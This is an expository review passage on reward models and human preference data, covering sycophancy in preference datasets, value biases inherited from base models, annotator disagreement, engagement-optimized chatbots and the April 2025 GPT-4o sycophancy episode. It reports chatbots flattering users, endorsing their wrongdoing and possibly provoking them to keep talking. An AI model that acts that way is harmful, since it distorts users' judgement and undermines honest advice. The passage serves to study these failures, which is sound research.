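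### Warranted and unwarranted agreement

Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) takes this into account in re-examining human choices. An AI grader, which matched human judgements about 92% of the time, assessed whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

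| User's claim | Anthropic's comparisons | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested claims about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often appears where agreement is right. This is true of Anthropic's data and Community Alignment, but the last row shows a problem on Arena, where visitors favoured agreement most when someone was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Arena visitors may have had more reason to want approval than Anthropic's crowdworkers, because they judge answers to their own questions, while the crowdworkers played the role of a user.

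A reward model can learn sycophancy from a dataset even if every choice in it is sensible. If users are usually right, the preferred response usually agrees with the user, and the reward model may learn to favour agreement even when the user is wrong. Heavy optimization against the reward model can then turn a small scoring error into a large change in behaviour.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, examined when sycophancy appears during training. They tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after training on comparisons. Training on comparisons raised sycophancy in four of the nine tests, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increase came later, when OLMo 3's agreement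 with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% after reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

These results make it hard to blame sycophancy mainly on annotators. But the study did not test reinforcement learning against a reward model, because all three developers trained directly on comparisons, with direct preference optimization or a similar method. Human choices could also still be an indirect source of sycophancy if some of the example answers used for fine-tuning came from assistants trained on such choices.

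### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Audits of agreement or length depend on the answers in a dataset. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) instead had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models were built on either Meta's Llama 3, which has about 128,000 tokens, or Google's Gemma 2, which has about 256,000. The tokens include parts of words, emoji and fragments of code.

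All ten reward models ranked high on RewardBench, but they gave their highest scores to different words. One developer trained two reward models on the same comparisons, starting from different base models. The one built on Gemma scored versions of "love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored versions of "freedom" highest. Across all ten, the choice of base model accounted for more than a quarter of the variation in how much their word rankings differed.

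The scores also depended on the wording of the question. The models distinguished more finely among positive words when the question was about the greatest thing, and among negative words when it was about the worst. They also overrated common words. More seriously, some gave very low scores to words for groups such as Black people, Jews and gay people. The researchers suspect that harmlessness training is the cause, because a model may learn to penalize such words themselves if they appear mainly in hateful requests.

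In a second study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used two dictionaries that psychologists had compiled to measure values in text. One sorts words into agency, which concerns a person's own goals ("success", "freedom", "ability"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). They scored 263 of these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

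Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The order reversed when the question was about the worst thing, so a preference for familiar words doesn't explain the difference. The difference was medium-sized by the usual standard (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). The ten highest-scoring words of the Gemma-based models included, on average, five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama-based models.

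The second dictionary covers five moral concerns. On positive questions, Llama-based models favoured words for authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models favoured words for care, loyalty and sanctity. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, however, the difference between the two groups went the same way when the question asked for the worst thing. If the scores reflected values, a word that scored highly on positive questions should not also score highly as the worst thing, so the results for these three concerns are weaker evidence about values.

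### Tracing the difference to the base models

Christian and colleagues found the same split in the language models from which the reward models started, including versions that had received no training after predicting text. They compared the models with a formula related to direct preference optimization, which treats the log ratio between two models' probabilities as a reward. If Gemma gives a word probability p and Llama gives it q, the plain log ratio can be huge for a nonsense token that neither model would ever produce. They therefore weighted it by the average probability:

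score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p).

Suppose Gemma answers "love" half the time and Llama a tenth of the time. The score is the average of the two probabilities times the log of Llama's probability divided by Gemma's. Here that is 0.3 × log 0.2, or about −0.48, which strongly suggests that Gemma favours the word. If Gemma's probability is one in a trillion and Llama's is one in a million, the log ratio is 13.8, but the score is only about 0.000007 because both probabilities are tiny. As a check, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the score identified all ten.

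They then compared small versions of the real models. Of 85,517 shared tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score, meaning it was the most typical of Llama. "Love" came second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model. The models had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

### How many comparisons it takes to close the gap

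Published reward models differ in many ways besides their base models, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings for both. They scored the vocabulary after every 1,000 training steps.

During training on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first few checkpoints. Scores rose for agency words such as "choice" in the Gemma-based model and for communion words such as "families" in the Llama-based model. About a third of the way through training, the rankings settled and the gap stopped narrowing.

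The researchers repeated the experiment with 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another collection, Unified Feedback. More comparisons reduced the difference between the two models, but closing it took roughly 100,000. The source of the comparisons had little effect.

This number applies only to these two models and two groups of words. The researchers also tested a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one did. It still differed from the others after more than 100,000 comparisons, and the gap may have widened with the Skywork data.

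Two published reward models, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its values. Christian and colleagues did not test that explanation, so it is unclear from this pair whether ordinary training would leave such a gap.

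These amounts are much larger than the few thousand comparisons that can be enough for a reward model to start predicting choices usefully. Both findings can hold because most comparisons have nothing to do with whether love matters more than freedom. Where the data don't settle a question, the reward model keeps the tendency it started with, and a benchmark of ordinary comparisons is unlikely to reveal it. More data may therefore help remove inherited values even after accuracy has almost stopped improving, although fewer comparisons would probably suffice if they were chosen to bear on those values.

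A KL penalty does not solve the problem. It keeps an agent close to its own starting model, and the reward model may add the tendencies of its own base model. Using the same base model for both would reinforce one set of tendencies. But Malik and colleagues found that a reward model built on a different base model from the agent's can train the agent poorly.

### From one-word answers to conversations

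Christian and colleagues argue that the highest-scoring words matter most for an agent's behaviour, because training pushes the agent towards high scores. They did not train agents on the two kinds of reward model to see whether the agents behaved differently. If someone asks whether to take a job far from their family, a reward model that ranks "love" above "freedom" might give a higher score to advice to stay. Or it might score the answers by their clarity and length, so that the values in them barely affect the score.

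Movva and colleagues doubt that results from such an artificial question extend to ordinary prompts. Christian and colleagues reply that their findings hold across 54 wordings, and that their earlier searches for high-scoring multi-token answers gave similar results. This is good evidence that the preference for certain words is stable, but much weaker evidence about advice, where an answer may mention freedom only to argue against it. A more direct test would be to train two agents that differ only in the base model of their reward model and compare their answers to real dilemmas.

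Even a perfect audit could not show whether a reward model should favour love or freedom. The Llama-based and Gemma-based models converged after 100,000 comparisons because the data had gained influence over their scores, but the annotators might have been mistaken or unrepresentative. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many recorded choices aren't real preferences, because people often answer without having an opinion or form one on the spot from the way a question looks. In two RLHF datasets they analysed, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

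## Surveys of how preferences differ between people and countries

If removing some annotators can reverse a majority, it matters who the annotators are. For years, most researchers paid little attention to this. In their 2023 survey of feedback learning, Kirk and colleagues found at least 13 papers in which the researchers did some of the feedback work themselves, such as writing principles or judging answers. In most papers that aimed at human values, researchers assumed these were universal. Two later datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, link each comparison to the person who made it and record details such as age, gender and country.

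### PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), using Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The UK and US samples had about 300 people each and were matched to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers ran 33 separate national studies for the rest of the world so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate the sample.

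Participants first filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI. They then held up to six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-rated model. This produced 68,371 ratings from 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

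In the survey, participants largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their values, which had an average rating of 54. After each conversation, they rated how much the same qualities had mattered to their choice of model, and these ratings correlated only weakly with their survey answers. The researchers suggest that the subject, the models or the design of the task may have obscured the connection, but the result is a reason for caution in predicting people's choices from their general statements.

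Model rankings depended on who rated the models. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among US participants, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa. Rankings also varied with the type of conversation. Zephyr 7B did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

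These shifts are weak evidence of regional tastes. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the ten best models were almost tied, so chance alone could move a model several places. People also asked about different things. Older participants were more likely to discuss elections and travel, and people in the US asked about abortion more than people in any other region. People who asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, still disagreed somewhat, but they did not all see the same answers.

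The researchers also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. Larger groups tended to choose better than smaller ones, and groups of US men chose models that suited the US sample less well than those chosen by representative groups. Groups of 100 white participants seemed to choose slightly better for the US sample as a whole than representative groups of the same size, but worse for its non-white members, a loss that the average for the whole sample can hide.

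The most popular model in the US sample won only 45% of the time when it appeared with up to three others. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone. This is plausible, but the 45% win rate doesn't establish it, because people with identical tastes would also split their votes if the answers were about equally good.

### Preferences for answers nobody offered

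A varied group of annotators can reveal differences in preference only if the answers they compare also vary. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, annotators' choices between them cannot reveal this difference.

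The Bradley–Terry formula shows why. Suppose a person's score for an answer is wz + u. Here z is 1 if the answer draws on faith and 0 if it doesn't, w is how much the person likes or dislikes that, and u covers everything else. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w(z_A − z_B) + u_A − u_B).

When both answers are secular, z_A − z_B is zero and w disappears from the formula. The recorded choices are then equally probable under every value of w, so even a million such comparisons contain no information about it. If the model writes a faith-based reply once in a thousand tries, about one pair in 500 contains one reply of each kind, so only about 20 of ten thousand comparisons could help estimate w.

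Zhang and colleagues worked with the polling firm YouGov to survey 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests in their own language and chose among four answers to each. One was the default answer of a Llama model. The researchers had prepared the other three, two leaning towards opposite values and one balanced. They focused on traditional versus secular values and security versus self-expression, two contrasts that explain much of the variation in the World Values Survey.

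In all five countries, people's average choices clustered around the balanced position, but many people leaned clearly one way or the other. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers favoured secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people scored within the models' range. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because people chose among answers written to differ, while the models generated answers without that constraint. The main analysis also left out cases in which people chose the default answer.

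Four answers sampled independently from a typical model included at least one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one emphasizing security 30% of the time. Making the models' choice of words more random did not reliably raise these figures, but asking one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values" raised them to 60% and 53%.

They then tested whether this variety helps training. For each of PRISM's prompts, an AI judge always chose the answer closer to a given value, such as tradition. This removed human inconsistency, so the candidate answers were the main difference between the datasets. Training on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, barely moved an agent towards the chosen value. When the answers were deliberately varied and came from a single model, fine-tuned agents beat their original versions about 70% to 90%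 of the time. The same judge chose the training answers and graded the results, so the experiment shows that agents can learn what the judge classes as traditional values, which may differ from a traditional person's view of them.

Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built with this method, has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi, and the rest are in English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on the same text.

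Asking a model for varied values can lead it to insert them where they are irrelevant, which probably explains the mentions of sustainability that annotators disliked. The method also misses any view that the model does not generate.

### Why annotators disagree

Many disagreements have little to do with values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting mild disagreements. The researchers read samples of these pairs and identified likely causes, often more than one per pair.

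| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |

In one case, annotators disagreed over whether a 356-word or a 53-word answer was the better reply to someone asking if a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. Neither choice implies a moral conviction. Disagreements over refusals and safety are more likely to involve values, but they were common only in MultiPref, which includes prompts written to provoke harmful answers. The researchers also inferred these causes without asking the annotators, and the three researchers who labelled the pairs agreed with each other only moderately.

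Ordinary reward models failed to predict when people would disagree. The gap between their scores for two answers was about as large when annotators were divided as when they agreed. Using that gap to identify the divisive pairs worked slightly worse than chance, with a ROC-AUC of 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. Models trained to predict a range of scores did better, with 0.62 and 0.65.

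### Groups, individuals and inconsistency

When two people from different countries choose different answers, the difference may come from their countries, their individual tastes or chance. Repeated judgements can separate these causes.

Let q be the probability that a particular person picks answer A, which varies from person to person. Someone who judges the same pair twice, without remembering the first choice, makes the same choice with probability q² + (1 − q)². Averaging this over everybody and subtracting the agreement rate of two people drawn at random gives

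self-agreement − agreement between people = 2 × the variance of q.

This difference measures how much people's preferences really vary. Comparing pairs of people from the same country with pairs drawn from all countries shows how much of that variation is between countries.

Suppose people repeat their own choice 80% of the time, agree with a compatriot 65% of the time and agree with a random person from any country 62% of the time. Two random people then disagree 38% of the time. Of those 38 percentage points, 20 come from people's own inconsistency, 15 from differences between compatriots and only 3 from differences between countries.

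People are probably quite inconsistent in their own preferences. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons in total after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. With so few people, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. Still, annotators in the InstructGPT project, who compared a different set of answers, agreed with each other 73% of the time. If people agree with themselves no more often than that, much of the disagreement between annotators may be noise.

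Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, found a similar level of inconsistency within a single session. They invited PRISM's participants back in 2025, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each rated and ranked four models after talking to them. Participants ranked their highest-rated model first only 69% of the time. Their stated preferences about AI were more stable. When the researchers showed them what they had written two years earlier about what they wanted from AI, 92% said it still reflected their preferences, though nearly half made changes when given the option.

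### How much a country reveals

Differences between countries can look much larger when researchers combine many questions. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used the Integrated Values Survey, which is based on face-to-face interviews with nationally representative samples. From a person's answers, a simple classifier correctly identified which of five countries they came from 89% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

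Even when people's answers reveal their country, people in the same country may often disagree. If 60% of people in one country and 40% in another would say yes to each of 100 unrelated yes-or-no questions, counting a person's yes answers would identify their country about 98% of the time. Yet on any single question, two people from the same country would agree 52% of the time, and two people from different countries 48%. The count identifies the country by adding up many small differences. An agent trained on the average opinion in Brazil or Japan could therefore give recognizably Brazilian or Japanese answers and still suit many people there badly.

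Agarwal and colleagues used the survey to create about 500,000 artificial comparisons for 20 countries. Language models turned each respondent's answers into realistic requests, each with one reply that matched the respondent's views and one that did not. People in India, Brazil and Japan rated the answers of agents trained on these comparisons as more typical of their country's values than other models' answers. But these ratings don't show which answers people would want themselves, and the survey respondents never chose between the replies. Someone who tells an interviewer that children should be obedient may not want a chatbot to say so. This doubt is serious because survey answers were only weakly related to choices in PRISM.

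### Whose opinions reward models match

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with the opinions of demographic groups. Each model scored every possible answer to a survey question. Elle then converted the scores into shares,

share of answer a = exp(r(a)) / Σ exp(r(b)),

where the sum runs over all the possible answers b, and measured how close these were to the shares of people who gave each answer. A perfect match scores 1. For PRISM's participants as a whole, the models ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, and the choice of model mattered more than the choice of group.

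The models were more alike in which groups they matched best, with an average correlation of 0.67 between their rankings of the groups on US opinion surveys. They came closest to people from the South with less formal education, and were further from some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. Prompting the models to take a particular group's perspective did not overcome these biases.

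The method's results depend on the scale of a reward model's scores, which is arbitrary. If two answers score 0.1 and 0, their shares are 52.5% and 47.5%. Multiplying both scores by 50 changes the shares to 99% and 1% without changing which answer scores higher. A model whose scores are close together therefore seems to match any group that is evenly divided and to differ from any group with firm views. This could explain part of the gap for people with extreme political opinions.

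Such findings may also depend on the questions asked. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) reports that different language models tended to agree with the same demographic groups within a dataset, but that these groups differed between datasets.

### Reward models for groups and individuals

If people have consistent individual tastes, a reward model that takes into account who is asking should predict their choices better. It could even exceed the accuracy ceiling for models that give everybody the same scores. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared several personalized reward models with an ordinary one, all built on the same 8-billion-parameter language model.

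| Reward model | Accuracy on PRISM | Accuracy on Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, the same for everyone | 63.3% | 67.2% |
| Three earlier personalized models | 56.7% to 58.3% | 57.3% to 58.1% |
| P-GenRM | 65.3% | 72.7% |
| P-GenRM, average of 24 assessments | 68.1% | 75.9% |

P-GenRM uses some of a user's earlier choices to write a description of what the person seems to want, then turns it into weighted criteria for scoring new answers. In the last row, it averages 16 assessments for the user with eight based on people who have similar tastes. With only those eight, accuracy on PRISM was 57.7%, so even among people whom the method groups together, one person's preferences predict another's poorly.

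Personalization added 2 percentage points on PRISM and about 5 on Arena, and repeated assessments added another 3 on each. Not all of this gain comes from knowing the user, because P-GenRM also reasons before it scores, while the ordinary model doesn't. The test also used people selected because their choices seemed suitable for personalization, so the gain for a typical user may be smaller.

Demographic details helped very little in predicting people's preferences. When Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model a PRISM participant's age, gender, education, religion, location and similar facts, its accuracy rose from 62.4% to 63.3%. The participant's own instructions for how an AI should behave raised it to 64.2%. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) likewise found that descriptions based on past choices predicted PRISM preferences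 about 4 points better than demographics did.

However, past choices are hard to use well. In *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026), predictions on PRISM were worse with summaries of a person's full history than with no personal information. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether models can judge answers for a particular user, and the best model scored below 76% in every subject area. The typical PRISM participant made only 19 comparisons, which may be too few to distinguish lasting tastes from passing ones.

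In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues trained one agent on the pooled PRISM comparisons and another that also learned a separate representation of each participant. The same participants then compared these agents, without knowing which was which, with the original Llama model and a version whose prompt described them. After one reply, they preferred the agent with separate representations 32% of the time, the agent trained only on the pooled comparisons 29%, the original 22% and the prompted version 18%.

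After longer conversations, the agent trained on everyone's comparisons scored 4.3 points higher than the original on a 100-point scale. Personalized training added only another 1.5 points, so most of the improvement came from training on everyone's comparisons. Reply length also accounts for some of the improvement, because both trained agents wrote longer replies than the original, and the prompted version wrote the shortest. The trained agents also flattered people more and presented themselves more as friends, and people rated replies with these traits higher. Personalization could make the flattery worse if the agent learns how each person likes to be flattered.

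### The limits of online samples

All PRISM participants speak English and do paid tasks online. More than 65% are white and over 40% come from the UK or the US, according to Agarwal and colleagues. A Prolific worker in Nairobi may have more in common with one in London than with most other Kenyans, so the dataset may understate differences between countries. Only about a third of the participants returned for PRISM-X, and they may be people who particularly like using chatbots.

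Community Alignment includes people who speak other languages, but its annotators also came through a data-labelling platform. Only 2,215 of them belong to the subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. The reward models that Verhoeven and colleagues studied showed traces of how the researchers had recruited people.

Some countries have almost no participants. Agarwal and colleagues also wanted to test their agents with people in Malaysia and Zimbabwe, but Prolific had too few participants there. Researchers can give more weight to answers from underrepresented groups, but this helps only if the participants resemble the rest of their group.

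## Evidence from chatbots in public use

Paid participants judge answers because a researcher asked them to, and they have little to lose by choosing badly. People who turn to a chatbot for company or advice bring their own problems and may act on what they read. They also give developers constant free feedback by replying, leaving, asking for another answer, pressing a thumbs-up button or returning the next day. Evidence from public use can therefore show what happens when feedback arrives at scale and real decisions depend on the answers. Its main weakness is that companies often change several things at once and publish few details, so it is hard to tell which change produced an effect.

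### Rewarding longer conversations

Chai Research runs an app on which millions of people a day chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained reward models on users' behaviour instead of comparisons of replies. In the simplest version, a reply counted as good if the user kept talking after it. Other versions used star ratings, or whether the user pressed the button to request a different reply.

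The bot was a 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on novels, because training on ordinary conversations had made its replies bland. It generated four candidate replies to each message, and the reward model chose the one the user saw. The researchers randomly assigned some users to this system and others to the same bot without a reward model. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than most data from public use.

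Training the reward model on more data made conversations longer. The researchers used between 62,000 and 24 million examples, and each tenfold increase added about 11 percentage points to the gain in average length. With 24 million examples, conversations were about 50% longer than without a reward model, although 14 points of this gain came from better settings, such as giving the reward model more of the conversation. Making the reward model ten times larger added only 5 points.

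The company cared most about retention, the share of new users who were still using the app 30 days later. The table shows how three reward models changed both measures, compared with the bot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
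| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

If 10 out of 100 new users would otherwise have stayed, an increase of 30.3% means about 13 did. Of the three reward models, the one that lengthened conversations most kept the fewest users, so conversation length was a poor guide even to the company's own goal. A bot can apparently prolong a conversation without making people want another.

Star ratings were less useful because users gave the top rating of four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, so most of the information was in the few low ratings. A reward model trained to recognize four-star replies had almost no effect on conversation length, while one trained to recognize replies with at least three stars increased it by about 10%.

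Users' behaviour also depends on more than what a chatbot writes. When Irvine and colleagues delayed every reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter. A company that released a better but slower model might wrongly conclude that people disliked its answers.

These tests show that the reward models changed what users did, but not how the models caused the change. The researchers did not report what kinds of reply the reward models scored highly, or whether users were better off for talking longer. A reply may keep someone talking because it is funny, ends with a question or makes them angry.

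### What different signals teach

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) used people's replies to a chatbot as feedback. Their data included 3.1 million messages that Meta's BlenderBot had sent to members of the public between August 2022 and January 2023. For each of several signals in people's replies, they trained a classifier to predict whether a message would produce it. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate messages, and the classifier chose one.

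Five crowdworkers compared each chosen reply with the ordinary bot's reply. GPT-3.5 labelled which replies were controversial or unfriendly, and its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time. In the table, the net preference is the percentage of comparisons that the chosen reply won minus the percentage it lost.

| What the classifier predicted | Net preference | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
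|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the ordinary bot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user responds at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The user responds positively, in at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| The user responds joyfully, in at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Pang and colleagues suggest that the bot whose replies were chosen to get any response sometimes provoked people into responding. Selecting for joy, by contrast, halved the share of controversial replies. Overall preferences would not have revealed this difference, because the crowdworkers liked the replies chosen to draw out 20 words at least as much as those chosen for joy.

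The harmful effects are less certain than the helpful one. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests about 200 replies for each signal. The rise in unfriendly replies from 9% to 12.5% would then be a difference of only seven replies, which could easily be due to chance. The fall in controversial replies from 17% to 8.5% is much less likely to be due to chance.

The researchers warn that a cheerful bot that avoids controversy may prevent people from discussing injustice or an upsetting event in their own lives. Most signals also made the bot ask for information more often. It did so in 60% of its replies when the classifier looked for any response of at least five words that was not negative, compared with 32.5% for the ordinary bot.

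No member of the public talked to these new versions, so it is unknown whether people would have stayed longer or come back. The Chai tests, in contrast, measured what users did but not what the bots said to them. Provocation is a plausible explanation for some of Chai's longer conversations, but neither study tested it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A change in feedback affected a much more widely used system, OpenAI's ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

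OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning for each new version combines reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec, and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

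Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it separately. Together, the company believes, they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A simple formula shows how this can happen:

R = (1 − w) · main score + w · user feedback score,

where w is the weight on user feedback. Suppose that a candid answer has a main score of 1.0 and a feedback score of 0.2, while a flattering answer has 0.6 and 0.8. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its own.) When w is 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.84 to 0.64. When w is 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60. The main signal still favours candour by as much as before, but training now pushes the agent towards flattery.

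### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI tested the update in several ways before releasing it. Results from the automatic evaluations, which covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, looked good, but none of the evaluations required for a release measured sycophancy. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

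The company also ran an A/B test, as Chai had, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, choices between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Users seemed to like the new version, but measuring how much people like a model cannot reveal that it has become sycophantic. The training had used much the same kind of evidence, so behaviour that the training had encouraged was likely to score well in the test.

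Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off, though none identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update because users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete, early use had shown that something was wrong. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

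The company then said that problems with honesty, reliability or personality could now block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B test looked good. It added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional trial phase in which users could give early feedback. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. These changes are sensible, but long-term satisfaction is also an imperfect measure, because a person who has come to depend on praise may remain satisfied for years.

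OpenAI called its explanation of the episode an early assessment, and said that user feedback had probably amplified the shift and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. This is more cautious than the common interpretation that the episode proves thumbs-up data made ChatGPT sycophantic. To separate the effects of three changes and their combinations, a developer would have to train eight versions of the model, one for each possible combination. OpenAI published no such comparison. The episode supports a stronger conclusion about testing, because the company's records show directly that users' approval did not reveal that an update was harmful.

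### What flattering advice does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a controlled experiment to test whether flattery itself causes people to rate answers more highly, which OpenAI's account does not establish. They also measured how flattery affected people's judgement.

The researchers first checked how often 11 leading models approve of what users have done. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask if they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models endorsed the person's actions in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of actions in a set of statements about harmful behaviour, such as forging a supervisor's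 signature. These percentages leave out answers that neither approved nor disapproved.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person to be wrong, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of the person's actions. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot's flattering version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

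People who talked to the flattering chatbot were more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers about half a point higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received flattering advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

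Making the reply neutral in tone rather than warm did little to reduce its effect on people's judgement. The effect was also about the same whether participants believed that the reply came from a person or an AI, even though they trusted the AI less. Many described the flattering chatbot as objective or honest.

The study compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't separate how much flattery raised people's confidence from how much criticism lowered it. In the third experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, so for some participants a stronger belief that they were right may not have been a mistake. The first two experiments avoided this problem and showed larger effects on judgement, but the conflicts were imaginary. All three measured people's intentions shortly after one exchange,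 not what they did later.

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues show that an incentive for sycophancy exists, but they do not prove that training on participants' ratings produces a sycophantic agent, because the team did not train a model on them. Even a half-point advantage would be easy to detect in feedback from millions of users. The result also fits the finding that visitors to Arena favour agreement most when a user is wrong about a moral or personal matter.

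### How Arena turns votes into rankings

Arena, which began as Chatbot Arena in 2023 and was later called LMArena, is the largest public source of comparisons between conversational agents. By May 2025 it had collected more than 3 million votes on over 400 models, according to LMArena. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Arena counts only votes cast before the models' names are shown, so brand should not affect the result.

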